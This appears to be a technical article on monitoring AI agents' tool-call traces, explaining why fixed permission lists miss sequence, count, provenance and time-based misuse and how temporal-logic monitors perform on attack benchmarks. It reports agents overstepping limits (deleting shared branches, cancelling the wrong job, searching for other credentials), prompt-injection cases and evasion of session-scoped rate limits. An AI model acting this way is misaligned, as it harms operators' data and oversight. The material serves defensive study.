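# Monitoring AI agents' tool-call traces for misuse that fixed permission rules cannot describe

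## Tool calls, traces and permission rules

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in several steps. A tool is a function in other software, such as one that searches a database, sends an email, cancels an order or deletes a file. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes tools as a way to extend an agent through the programming interfaces of existing applications. The model only writes text, so to use a tool it writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the function and gives the arguments. The program around the model runs the function and returns the result as text for the model to read. The model then makes another tool call, or stops and reports.

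An agent's mistakes affect more than the text it writes. A wrong argument in a deletion call, for example, deletes the wrong thing. Companies that run agents guard against such mistakes by writing permission rules, which set in advance what the agent may call, and by recording and reviewing what the agent did.

### One run, call by call

A constructed example shows what such a record looks like. A company keeps copies of its databases, known as snapshots, from which it can restore lost data. Old snapshots cost money to store, so once a week an agent clears them out. It has four tools:

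- `list_snapshots` returns the name, age and description of each snapshot of a database;
- `delete_snapshot` permanently deletes one snapshot;
- `export_report` saves a report to a location that the call names;
- `send_message` sends a text to a recipient that the call names.

All four tools are on the agent's static allow-list, a fixed rule that permits or refuses each call based only on its tool name and arguments. This list permits the four tools with any arguments and refuses all others. Here is one week's run in full.

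| Step | Entry | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | Delete snapshots of `orders-test` older than 30 days, save a report, tell the database team | |
| 2 | Call to `list_snapshots` | database: `orders-test` | `orders-test-01`, 41 days; `orders-test-02`, 36 days; `orders-test-03`, 6 days |
| 3 | Call to `delete_snapshot` | name: `orders-test-01` | deleted |
| 4 | Call to `delete_snapshot` | name: `orders-test-02` | deleted |
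| 5 | Call to `export_report` | location: `reports/weekly`; text: two snapshots deleted, one kept | saved |
| 6 | Call to `send_message` | recipient: `database-team`; text: cleanup finished, report in `reports/weekly` | sent |
| 7 | Closing text | Two snapshots deleted, report saved, team informed | |

This is a trace, the ordered record of one run, with its messages, tool calls, arguments and results. Nothing is wrong with this one, because both deletions were of snapshots that step 2 had listed as older than 30 days. A reviewer can confirm this because the trace includes both the listing and the deletions.

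Real traces are longer. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a recorded session in which one request led to ten tool calls in 97 seconds, spread over a main agent and two subagents, which are agents that take on part of the task. OpenAI turns tracing on by default for new sessions, and its dashboard shows each call's tool, arguments and, where available, result. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, tracing is also normally on by default in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommends recording the name of each tool but makes arguments and results opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. A team that kept that default for the snapshot agent would be able to see that it deleted two snapshots, but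 not which ones.

### Misuse and its three causes

Misuse means harmful or unauthorised use of a tool, whether or not anyone intends harm. The cause can be an error, where the agent gets a fact wrong; overreach, where it goes beyond the task; or a prompt injection, where someone plants text in something the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction.

The snapshot agent could go wrong in each of these ways. It might list the snapshots of `orders`, the live database, instead of `orders-test`, and delete copies that the company needs. It might delete the two old test snapshots, find the storage still nearly full, and delete the recent one too. Or a snapshot's description might contain an instruction to send the full snapshot list to an outside address before deleting anything, and the agent might comply. Every call in these three runs uses a tool on the allow-list.

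Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several real incidents of this kind from an internal log for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. In a third case, the agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

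Error and overreach are hard to separate in such cases. Anthropic classes the deletion of remote branches as overeager behaviour, yet says the deletion began with a misread instruction. The label makes little difference to stopping the call, since Anthropic prescribes blocking the action whatever the cause. Its list also includes a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, and the company evaluates each model it releases for this. Ordinary misuse is hard to spot because it involves no hostile reasoning, and an overreaching agent's behaviour looks like normal problem-solving.

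None of the three bad snapshot runs would end with an error message, because `delete_snapshot` returns "deleted" whether the snapshot was the right one or the wrong one. Conventional monitoring counts failed requests and slow responses, so these runs look healthy, which is why teams began to read traces. AWS's *Debugging production agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an agent that was told to reach an exact answer of 25% and "never give up". The dashboard showed about 267,000 tokens (units of text) consumed and an error rate of 0%. The log of tool calls showed 86 nearly identical calls to the same calculation, each a near miss such as 24.954%. That agent wasted only money, but the error rate would still have been 0% if the repeated call had been a deletion.

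### Permission rules in common use

The simplest permission rule names a tool and permits or forbids it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a call run without confirmation, an ask rule requires the user's confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A rule that denies every command beginning with `aws` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names that exact command.

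Claude Code enforces these rules in the surrounding program, not in the model, so instructions in a prompt cannot change which calls the program allows. Even if planted text leads the model to request a forbidden call, as in a prompt injection, the program blocks it.

Rules can also limit a tool's arguments. A Claude Code user can confine web requests to one domain, file reads to one folder, or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to those that begin with `git log`. The operator of the snapshot agent could restrict `delete_snapshot` to names that begin with `orders-test-`. That limit would have stopped the deletions in the live database, but not the overreaching run, because the recent snapshot's name also begins with `orders-test-`.

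Developers use an approval prompt for tool calls that should be neither always allowed nor always blocked. The prompt pauses the run and asks a person to approve or reject one call. In Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description, and lets the user run it once, allow commands of that form without further prompts, or refuse. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how developers can add approval to their own agents, using the example of a tool that cancels customer orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model requests a cancellation, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns its saved state. The same run resumes once the application approves or rejects the request, even much later. OpenAI's *Human in the loop* adds that the developer can replace the fixed mark with a function that decides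 whether each call needs approval.

Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, documentation for another developer toolkit, states that tools run by default without pausing for approval. It suggests requiring approval for tools that modify data, spend money, run code, send messages or read private data. At least `delete_snapshot` and `send_message` are candidates under that advice. The snapshot agent's operator allows both without approval, which is understandable for a weekly job that nobody wants to supervise.

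Approval prompts probably give less protection than they appear to, even when someone is there to answer them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network. The other 720 would each have prompted the user for approval in manual mode, and an automated reviewer rejected 7 of them. If that reviewer judged correctly, a person would have answered about a hundred harmless prompts for each one worth refusing.

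Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, and describes an experiment on how this affects their attention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session, and partway through it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These results call for some caution because the testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the results to justify making that classifier the default. The artificial setting is a less likely explanation for the decline over the session, because it stayed the same throughout.

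People also avoid permission prompts by writing very broad allow rules. Both Trębacz and colleagues and Anthropic found users who allow every command that begins with `python`. Because a Python script can start almost any other program, such a rule permits nearly everything.

### Before the call or after it

Permission rules and approval prompts are inline checks, which run before a call and can stop it. Inline checks do not have to be fixed rules. Claude Code also supports hooks, which are programs the operator supplies to inspect a call before it runs and block it if necessary. The deny and ask rules still apply even when a hook has approved the call. In auto mode, calls that the simpler rules have not settled go to a language-model classifier, which decides based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. An operator can choose when a check runs separately from how much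 of the trace it considers.

After-the-fact monitoring reviews calls that have already run, so it can only limit or repair the harm. OpenAI builds its traces once a turn (one cycle of the agent's work) has ended, so a monitor that reads them can detect a wrong deletion only after the snapshot is gone. It can then alert the database team and hold back next week's run, but it can't restore the snapshot unless another copy exists. However, it adds no delay to the work and can examine the whole run, while an inline check at step 3 of the example has no information about steps 4 to 7. Some monitors fall between these two types because they follow events while the agent is working. OpenAI also publishes live events of this kind, and a monitor that follows them may be too late to stop the first bad deletion but still in time to stop the second.

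### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 20 are harmful, and a monitor flags 18 of the harmful runs and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 18/20, or 90%, and its false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%.

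The team receives 67 alerts, and only 18 concern a harmful run. Nearly three in four alerts are false, even though both rates sound good, because harmful runs are rare. If only 2 of the 1,000 runs were harmful and both rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 50 false alarms and about 2 true ones.

Publications use other names for these quantities and often count calls where the definitions above count runs. Anthropic reports a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that its classifier lets through, which is 100% minus the detection rate. The classifier's first stage, a quick filter tuned to flag too much rather than too little, missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. The second stage, which reasons at more length about the flagged calls, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised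 misses to 17%. The full system therefore detected 83% of the overeager actions, though with only 52 cases, each one changes that figure by about two percentage points.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate is per call, so if false alarms were independent, a harmless run of 50 such calls would have an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18). This is acceptable in Anthropic's design because the agent can retry after a blocked call. It receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to proceed. A monitor that sent each alarm to a person would be far more expensive to run at the same false-alarm rate.

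## What a fixed permission rule cannot express

All three bad runs of the snapshot agent passed its static allow-list. The `orders-test-` limit on deletions would have stopped one of them, and a similar limit allowing `send_message` only to `database-team` would have kept the snapshot list from going to the outside address. Neither limit would have stopped the overreaching run. Many useful rules depend on what happened earlier in the run, and no list of allowed calls can express them.

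### Order and number make no difference

A static allow-list is a yes-or-no test on single calls. Let A be the set of calls that pass. A call includes its arguments, so deleting `orders-test-01` and deleting `orders-test-02` are separate members of A. The list permits a run if every call in the run belongs to A, so the permitted runs are all the finite sequences of members of A, in any order and with any number of repeats. The standard notation for this set is A*.

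If a list permits a run, it therefore also permits the same calls in a different order, or with some repeated or left out, because each call still belongs to A. If it permits two runs separately, it also permits them joined end to end. Deny rules don't change this, because they only remove calls from A, and the list still permits every sequence of the remaining calls.

This gives a simple way to check whether a list can express a rule. Take runs that the rule should allow, then reorder, repeat or join their calls. If the result breaks the rule, no list can enforce the rule without also refusing at least one of the good runs. Here are three rules that fail the check:

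- **Delete only one snapshot per run.** Suppose one run deletes `orders-test-01` and another deletes `orders-test-02`. A list that permits both runs also permits them joined together, and the joined run deletes two snapshots.
- **Do not delete anything after the task is done.** In the good run above, the agent deletes two snapshots and then tells the database team that the cleanup has finished. The list also permits the same calls with the message first and the deletions afterwards.
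- **Export only before reading customer data.** An agent that uploads its working folder and then opens the customer records does no harm. With the two calls the other way round, the folder may contain customer data when the agent uploads it.

The operator can still prevent the bad runs by removing one of the calls from the list, but then the agent can't do the part of its job that needs that call.

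*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three shell commands. A coding agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, a site where developers share code. It then copies the company's confidential server inventory over the report and runs the upload command again. The first and third commands are identical, yet a monitor has to allow the first and refuse the third. A test that looks only at the command cannot do this, because it gives the same result for identical commands.

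### What each kind of rule has to store

Checking a rule that a list can't express requires some record of the run so far. The table sorts rules by how much a check must store and gives an example of each for the snapshot agent.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the check stores |
|---|---|---|
| Test on one call | Delete only snapshots whose names begin with `orders-test-` | Nothing |
| Finite automaton | Delete at most two snapshots | One of a fixed number of states |
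| Counter | Never make more deletions than there have been approvals | A number with no upper limit |
| Quantification over data | Delete a snapshot only after an approval for that snapshot | Every name approved so far |
| Time limit | Delete it only if that approval is less than 24 hours old | The names and the times |
| Judgement of meaning | Give the database team a truthful account of the cleanup | The text, which something must then interpret |

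A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as calls arrive. To allow at most two deletions, it needs one state each for zero, one and two deletions so far, and it refuses any deletion in the last state. A limit of k deletions takes k + 1 states. Automata can also handle simple rules about order, such as "list the snapshots before deleting any". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor built on this principle. Its rules use a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". ContrAgent translates each rule into an automaton that follows the agent's calls.

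No finite automaton can check the rule "never more deletions than approvals". Suppose that an automaton with n states could. There are n + 1 possible counts of approvals from 0 to n, which is more than the number of states, so two different counts, i and a larger j, must leave the automaton in the same state. From then on, it can't distinguish the two runs. It must accept j deletions after j approvals, so it also accepts j deletions after only i approvals, which breaks the rule.

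A counter can ensure that deletions never outnumber approvals. It goes up by one at each approval and down by one at each deletion, and the check blocks a deletion when the counter is at zero. In practice, an automaton with 1,001 states could do the same for any run with at most 1,000 approvals, but a counter is far easier to write and read. ContrAgent keeps its counters outside the automaton, which receives only the result of comparing a count with a fixed limit.

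However, a counter takes no account of what each approval was for. If someone approves the deletion of `orders-test-01` and the agent deletes `orders-test-03`, the numbers match. The operator needs a rule that applies to each object separately. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to earlier events, to the data in them and to the time between them. Their rule for deletions is:

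□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every object a", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". The whole formula means that the agent may destroy an object only after an approval for that same object.

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the limits of fixed permission rules with two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email, where an attacker planted it. The final call contains an account number in both runs but doesn't show where that number came from. A rule that permits transfers only to payees from earlier account data allows the first transfer but not the second.

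A rule with a time limit also depends on how much time has passed between events. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allows an export only if the user gave consent in the previous 24 hours. The monitor passed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged the same export 48 hours after consent, and passed it again after the user renewed consent. The researchers wrote these logs themselves because the published attack collections contain no timestamps, so the test shows that the rule works as intended but not how often agents act on expired consent.

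None of these rules can judge what a text means. A check can confirm that the snapshot agent sent a message to the database team after its last deletion, but not that the message was true unless something interprets the text. STAC is a collection of 483 recorded attacks built from harmless-looking calls, and Kekatos and colleagues classify about 29% of them as needing this kind of judgement. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the recorded runs in one collection of coding-agent work, and 22.1% in another, need someone or something to inspect the content.

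Kekatos and colleagues sort policies into four classes that match parts of this ladder. Action-local policies depend only on the current call. Relational policies compare it with data from earlier in the trace, as the payee rule does. Metric policies also set how recent an earlier event must be to count. Content-semantic policies depend on the meaning of free text. The scheme has no separate class for counts with no time limit, such as "at most two deletions", but this gap is minor because their logic can also count, and their timed rules include a limit of two device actions in six hours.

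A rule's class describes the rule as written, but the rule may do less on a real trace. If the trace never records approvals, a rule that requires approval for deletions flags every deletion, so it works no better than a list that forbids deletion.

### What a monitor can enforce by refusing calls

Rules that use the whole history of a run still have a limit when the only response is to stop the agent. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable security policies* (2000) sets out this limit for monitors that watch a single run and can only halt it. The paper models these monitors as security automata. A security automaton changes state at each step the policy allows and halts the run when the next step has no matching state change. Unlike a finite automaton, it may have infinitely many states, so it can include counters, lists of approved names and clock times.

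Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, a limit that Sistla and colleagues acknowledge for their own system. A safety property is a rule that an agent always breaks at a definite step, and nothing it does later can repair the breach. For example, an agent breaks the rule "never more deletions than approvals" as soon as deletions outnumber approvals, even if more approvals follow.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties because it has to decide from the calls made so far. If it halts one run, it would also halt every other run that began the same way. Every run it rejects therefore has a beginning that no later call could make acceptable, which is the definition of violating a safety property.

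The rule "After every deletion, the agent eventually tells the database team" is outside this class. When the agent has just deleted a snapshot and sent nothing, it has not yet satisfied the rule, but it may still send the message. A monitor that refuses the deletion also blocks runs in which the agent would have sent the message. A monitor that allows the deletion can't do anything if the agent then stops without sending the message, since halting a finished run has no effect. Computer scientists call a rule that requires something to happen eventually a liveness property.

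A monitor that reads the finished trace can at least detect the missing message. ContrAgent treats such a rule as undecided while the run continues and records a failure if the session ends without the required response. After-the-fact monitoring can therefore give a final result for some rules that an inline check can't resolve.

Many agent platforms refuse a single call and let the agent continue. This is less disruptive than halting the run, but it still can't produce a call that the agent never makes. With a ten-minute deadline, a missing message becomes a definite breach, but stopping the agent at that point doesn't send the message. The operator can instead refuse a second deletion until the agent has reported the first. That rule is a safety property, but it doesn't guarantee a report of the last deletion. To guarantee every report, the surrounding program could send the messages itself.

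Some other rules require comparing several runs, so a monitor can't check them from a single trace. For example, an operator might require that a public report be the same whatever the confidential files contain. One trace doesn't show what the agent would have written if the files had been different. Sistla and colleagues list such rules among those their monitor can't precisely guarantee.

### Narrower arguments, rate limits and session flags

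An operator might object that ordinary permission rules can be fixed without this theory, by narrowing the permitted arguments, limiting the number of calls, or setting a flag once the agent has read something sensitive.

Restricting a call's arguments more tightly helps when the harm is visible in a single call. A bank could list the account numbers of all its approved suppliers, and the transfer to the attacker would fail. But the list would also block payments to a legitimate new supplier until someone added it. The snapshot agent's operator could check each week which snapshots are more than 30 days old and write a new list that permits only those deletions. This would stop the overreaching run. It works because someone writes the permission from the result of an earlier lookup, so the decision now depends on the history of the run. A program that does this automatically is enforcing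 a relational policy.

A rate limit counts earlier calls, so it is a sequence rule, a rule whose result for a call depends on earlier events in the trace. Unlike a list, it also has to specify which events to count. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a transfer limit of $5,000 that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

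The operator must also decide when the count starts again. *Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for its sequence rules, warns that the limits apply within one session. Each new session starts the count at zero, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that can choose its own identifier could therefore escape the limit by starting a new session, so the operator should set the identifier outside the agent's control.

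A session flag also adds memory, since it amounts to a finite automaton with two states. It can enforce "export only before reading customer data", but it is often too coarse. Sistla and colleagues consider a rule that blocks the upload of any file written after the agent read the confidential inventory. The rule blocks copies of the inventory, however many times the agent copies it. It also blocks a status report copied from a public template, because the agent made that copy after reading the inventory.

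Rate limits and flags are sensible fixes, but an operator who adds them no longer has a static allow-list. Kekatos and colleagues accept that a rule engine with enough custom code could perform the same checks as their temporal logic. They argue that people can audit and reuse a rule written in the logic more easily than code built for one application. This seems reasonable for a company with many agents, but a few lines of code may be enough for a single agent with one limit.

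### How much history current policy languages keep

Policy languages for agents differ in how much of a run their rules can use.

| Language or system | What a decision can depend on | What its rules miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The current request and data that the application supplies | Earlier calls, unless the application records them |
| Progent and AgentSpec | Mainly the current call | Most of the history, though accounts differ |
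| Dogwood | Earlier calls and results in one session, with counts and sums | Chains of copies longer than the operator wrote out |
| Tether | Labels that follow data from file to file | The number of calls so far |

Cedar, a permission language from AWS, gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before, according to InfoQ. However, *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes decisions that depend on both the request and data from the application. An application could count deletions and pass the total to Cedar with each request, and a Cedar rule could then refuse the third. Because the application would keep the count, the rule would be only as reliable as the application's counting code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also describes Cedar as stateless by design, and it leaves rules about required sequences of actions to future work.

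Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, moves this record-keeping into the policy engine. Before each decision, it evaluates a condition over the log of earlier events and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field. In one example from AWS's documentation, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the previous hour. Another example permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which is close to the payee rule of Kekatos and colleagues. A temporal operator can look back at most 24 hours, and each policy can contain at most three of them, so policies can't cover long or complicated histories. Dogwood also can't yet express liveness properties, but InfoQ lists support for them among AWS's plans.

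AWS uses Cedar for agent permissions partly because software can analyse Cedar policies automatically. For example, when an operator rewrites a policy, a program can search for any request that one version permits and the other refuses. If the program proves that there is none, the two versions are equivalent. According to InfoQ, policies with Dogwood's temporal conditions cannot be analysed this way, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

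Rules with memory can avoid this loss. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of their policy hold for runs of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. But the proofs cover a simplified model of the agent's actions, so they apply to a real agent only if the software translates its commands into that model correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether Progent and AgentSpec, two rule languages for agents, can take a run's history into account. Sistla and colleagues class both as stateless. Kekatos and colleagues rate both as partly able to check whole traces, counting what an operator could achieve with custom code. They also credit AgentSpec with some rules that use history. Xiao and colleagues describe AgentSpec's conditions as tests on the current context, but group Progent with systems that track data and privileges across a run. The disagreement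 is probably partly about definitions, since a language without built-in memory can still let a developer's code supply it. An operator who needs a particular sequence rule should test it in the language before relying on it.

Even a language with memory may store the wrong kind of information. Dogwood can block the upload of a file that the agent copied directly from the confidential inventory. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the operator needs another rule that links the two copies, and a third copy requires a third rule. The number of patterns grows quickly if there are several ways to copy a file. With two copying tools, the operator needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 patterns to cover chains of up to three copies, and none of them match a chain of four.

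Tether avoids this by giving each file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and passing the label along with every copy. A single rule against uploading sensitive files then covers a chain of copies of any length. But the labels can spread too far. When an agent searches the whole disk with a command that opens every file, Tether treats the agent as having read the sensitive ones and afterwards blocks some harmless actions. Tether also cannot yet limit the number of calls, which Sistla and colleagues leave to future work. An operator would currently need Tether's labels to stop a leak through several copies and a counter, such as Dogwood's, to stop a third deletion.

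## Scoring a trace against a written pattern

A trace score is a number that a monitor gives to a run, finished or not. The monitor flags the run if the score rises above a threshold. One way to compute the score is to write down a harmful pattern and add points for every call that fits it. In the following example, the pattern is an agent repeating a deletion that has already succeeded.

Suppose that `delete_snapshot` also accepts the word "oldest" instead of a name. A user asks the snapshot agent to delete the oldest snapshot of `orders-test`, and the agent makes four calls:

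| Call | Request | Result | Points | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `delete_snapshot("oldest")` | ok | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `delete_snapshot("oldest")` | timeout | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | `delete_snapshot("oldest")` | ok | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | `delete_snapshot("oldest")` | ok | 1 | 2.5 |

All four calls have the same text, so a static allow-list has to treat them alike. But each successful call removes the oldest remaining snapshot, which is a different one each time.

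Only calls after the first success earn points. A confirmed deletion adds 1. A timeout adds 0.5, because no answer arrived in time and the deletion may or may not have gone through. If both are equally likely, the score is the expected number of snapshots lost beyond the one the user wanted to delete. Here the agent deleted either three snapshots or four, which is two or three too many, so the score is 2.5. With a threshold of 1, this detector flags the run:

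```
score = 0
succeeded = false
for each call to delete_snapshot, in order:
    if succeeded:
        if result is "ok":       score = score + 1
        if result is "timeout":  score = score + 0.5
    else if result is "ok":
        succeeded = true
flag the run if score > 1
```

The score passes the threshold once the result of call 3 arrives, so a monitor that follows the run live could still stop call 4.

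### What counts as success

The detector must also avoid flagging harmless runs. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the three oldest snapshots. The agent calls `delete_snapshot("oldest")` three times and gets "ok" each time. The score is 2, so the detector raises a false alarm.

In another harmless run, the user asks for one deletion and the first call times out. The agent lists the snapshots, sees that the oldest is still there, and tries again successfully. The score is 0 because the detector starts counting only after a deletion succeeds. A cruder detector that flagged every repeated deletion would have raised a false alarm.

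The detector fails when the two situations occur together. If the user asks for three deletions and the second call times out without deleting anything, a careful agent checks and retries. Its deletion calls return ok, timeout, ok, ok, as in the harmful run. The two runs differ in what the user asked for, but the detector reads only the deletion calls, which are identical, so no choice of points or threshold can separate them.

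"Success" must therefore mean that the task has succeeded, and one successful call may be only part of the task. To know when the task is complete, the detector needs the requested scope, which in this case is the number of snapshots to delete:

```
done = 0
score = 0
for each call to delete_snapshot, in order:
    if done >= requested:
        if result is "ok":       score = score + 1
        if result is "timeout":  score = score + 0.5
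    else if result is "ok":
        done = done + 1
flag the run if score > 0.5
```

The harmful run still scores 2.5, and all the harmless runs score 0. The threshold can also be lower. With a threshold of 1, an agent that deleted two snapshots instead of one would have scored exactly 1 and not been flagged. Once the detector has the scope, one confirmed extra deletion is enough to flag the run.

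The score can still miss an extra deletion, because timeouts before the task is complete add no points. If the first call deletes a snapshot but times out, and the agent retries without checking, two snapshots are gone and the score is 0. The operator could require a fresh call to `list_snapshots` after every timeout. Making the tool accept only exact names would be safer still, because a repeated request to delete `orders-test-01` would delete nothing more.

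The instruction "Delete the oldest snapshot" sets `requested` to 1, but "clear out the old snapshots" gives no number, so a person or a language model has to interpret it. For the weekly cleanup, the scope is the set of names of snapshots that `list_snapshots` reported as more than 30 days old.

### Rules about earlier events

A temporal rule describes the order of events in a run and gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a number. The approval rule quoted earlier is one of these. In practice, a monitor looks for violations, so Kekatos and colleagues give it the rule in this form:

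destructive(a) ∧ ¬⧫ approved(a)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so the monitor raises an alarm if the agent destroys an object a that has no earlier approval event.

The monitor applies the rule by keeping a list of approved objects and looking up each object the agent destroys. The rule needs no points or threshold, and the alarm identifies the call that broke it.

However, the rule would pass the harmful run with four deletions if the user had approved the deletion of "oldest", because every call contains that word and the word would be on the list. Even with exact names, one approval under this formula covers any number of later actions on the same object. The approval rule and the deletion score therefore catch different mistakes, and both depend on the trace showing which object each call affected.

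### Five general rules on recorded attacks

To test how well such rules work, Kekatos and colleagues took recorded agent runs from three public collections and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal rules. AgentDojo tests prompt injection by planting instructions in material that an agent reads while it works with a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service or office account. STAC is the collection of attack chains mentioned earlier. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe.

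The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval before one class of risky action:

- destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it;
- removing a protection, such as disabling an alarm or unlocking a door;
- paying or transferring money;
- sending, sharing or uploading data;
- changing a device or a setting.

The replay software uses keywords in a tool's name to classify each call and to recognise approvals, which it identifies from words such as "confirm" and "authorize". In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the record. The software treats the confirmation call as an approval, so MonPoly reports no violation. But the agent made that call itself, so the call is weak evidence that any person agreed to the deletion.

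The rules in this test are also looser than the formula because the software drops the arguments of each call. An approval for one object therefore counts for every later action in the same run.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
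| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Three other monitoring programs flagged the same 347 STAC chains, which makes a programming error unlikely but doesn't show that the rules are good. Most of the chains that MonPoly missed ended in an action outside the five classes, such as a calendar change or an edit to a spam filter.

The AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Newer models may be vulnerable to different attacks, so the 70.1% may not apply to them. Across the 22 models in the AgentDojo recordings, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false alarms from 16.7% to 34.8%. The false-alarm rate probably depends more on the tasks than on the model, because any competent agent has to send emails and make payments to complete them.

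The false-alarm rate is too high for most uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 20 of them harmful, a monitor with the AgentDojo rates would flag 14 harmful runs and about 287 harmless ones, so only one alert in about 21 would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules can help people choose which runs to review but should not block calls automatically. Even then, reviewers would have to read about three runs in every ten.

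The main reason for the false alarms is that the AgentDojo traces never record an approval. The condition "no earlier approval" is always true, so the monitor flags every risky action it recognises. A simple list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results. The test therefore says little about temporal logic, and the results for each setting mostly reflect how often ordinary work involves a risky action:

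| AgentDojo setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office account | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The rule on destructive actions was best at telling attacks from ordinary work. It fired on 15.9% of successful attacks and 4.1% of harmless runs, a ratio of almost 4 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 for all five rules together. Deletions are apparently rarer than payments or emails in the harmless tasks, which would make them a better warning sign. But the rule fired on only five of the 123 harmless runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

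The keyword matching also caused errors. An early version of the software counted any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. The letters also occur in "slack", so 595 calls such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack setting from 40.3% to 63.9%. Other ways of sorting tools into classes gave AgentDojo detection rates between 69.0% and 79.9% and false-alarm rates between 26.0% and 43.9%. An operator who knows the agent's tools can avoid most of this uncertainty by assigning each tool to a class by hand.

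### The payee rule, step by step

A rule can be more precise if it uses the arguments of a call and their provenance, meaning where each value came from. The two banking runs described earlier show how this works, call by call:

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run | Known payees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Finds a supplier's invoice | Finds a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" | None |
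| `get_transactions` | Returns past payments, including some to the supplier | Returns the same payments | The supplier and other past payees |
| `send_money` | Pays the supplier | Pays the attacker | Unchanged |

The general payment rule flags both runs, because neither contains an approval. The payee rule flags a transfer only if the payee is unknown:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬⧫ known_payee(p)

A payee p becomes known when its account number appears after a label such as "recipient" or "sender" in the account data. The supplier's number follows such a label and the attacker's does not, so the monitor flags only the transfer to the attacker. Because the rule relies on the layout of the data, an attacker who can imitate that layout may be able to evade it.

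On the GPT-4o banking runs, the payee rule lowered the false-alarm rate from 44.0% to 24.0% and the detection rate from 79.2% to 70.0%. The starting figures differ from the banking figures above because they count only the payment rule, not all five rules. There were 25 harmless banking runs, so false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Of the 576 attacks, about 53 more went undetected.

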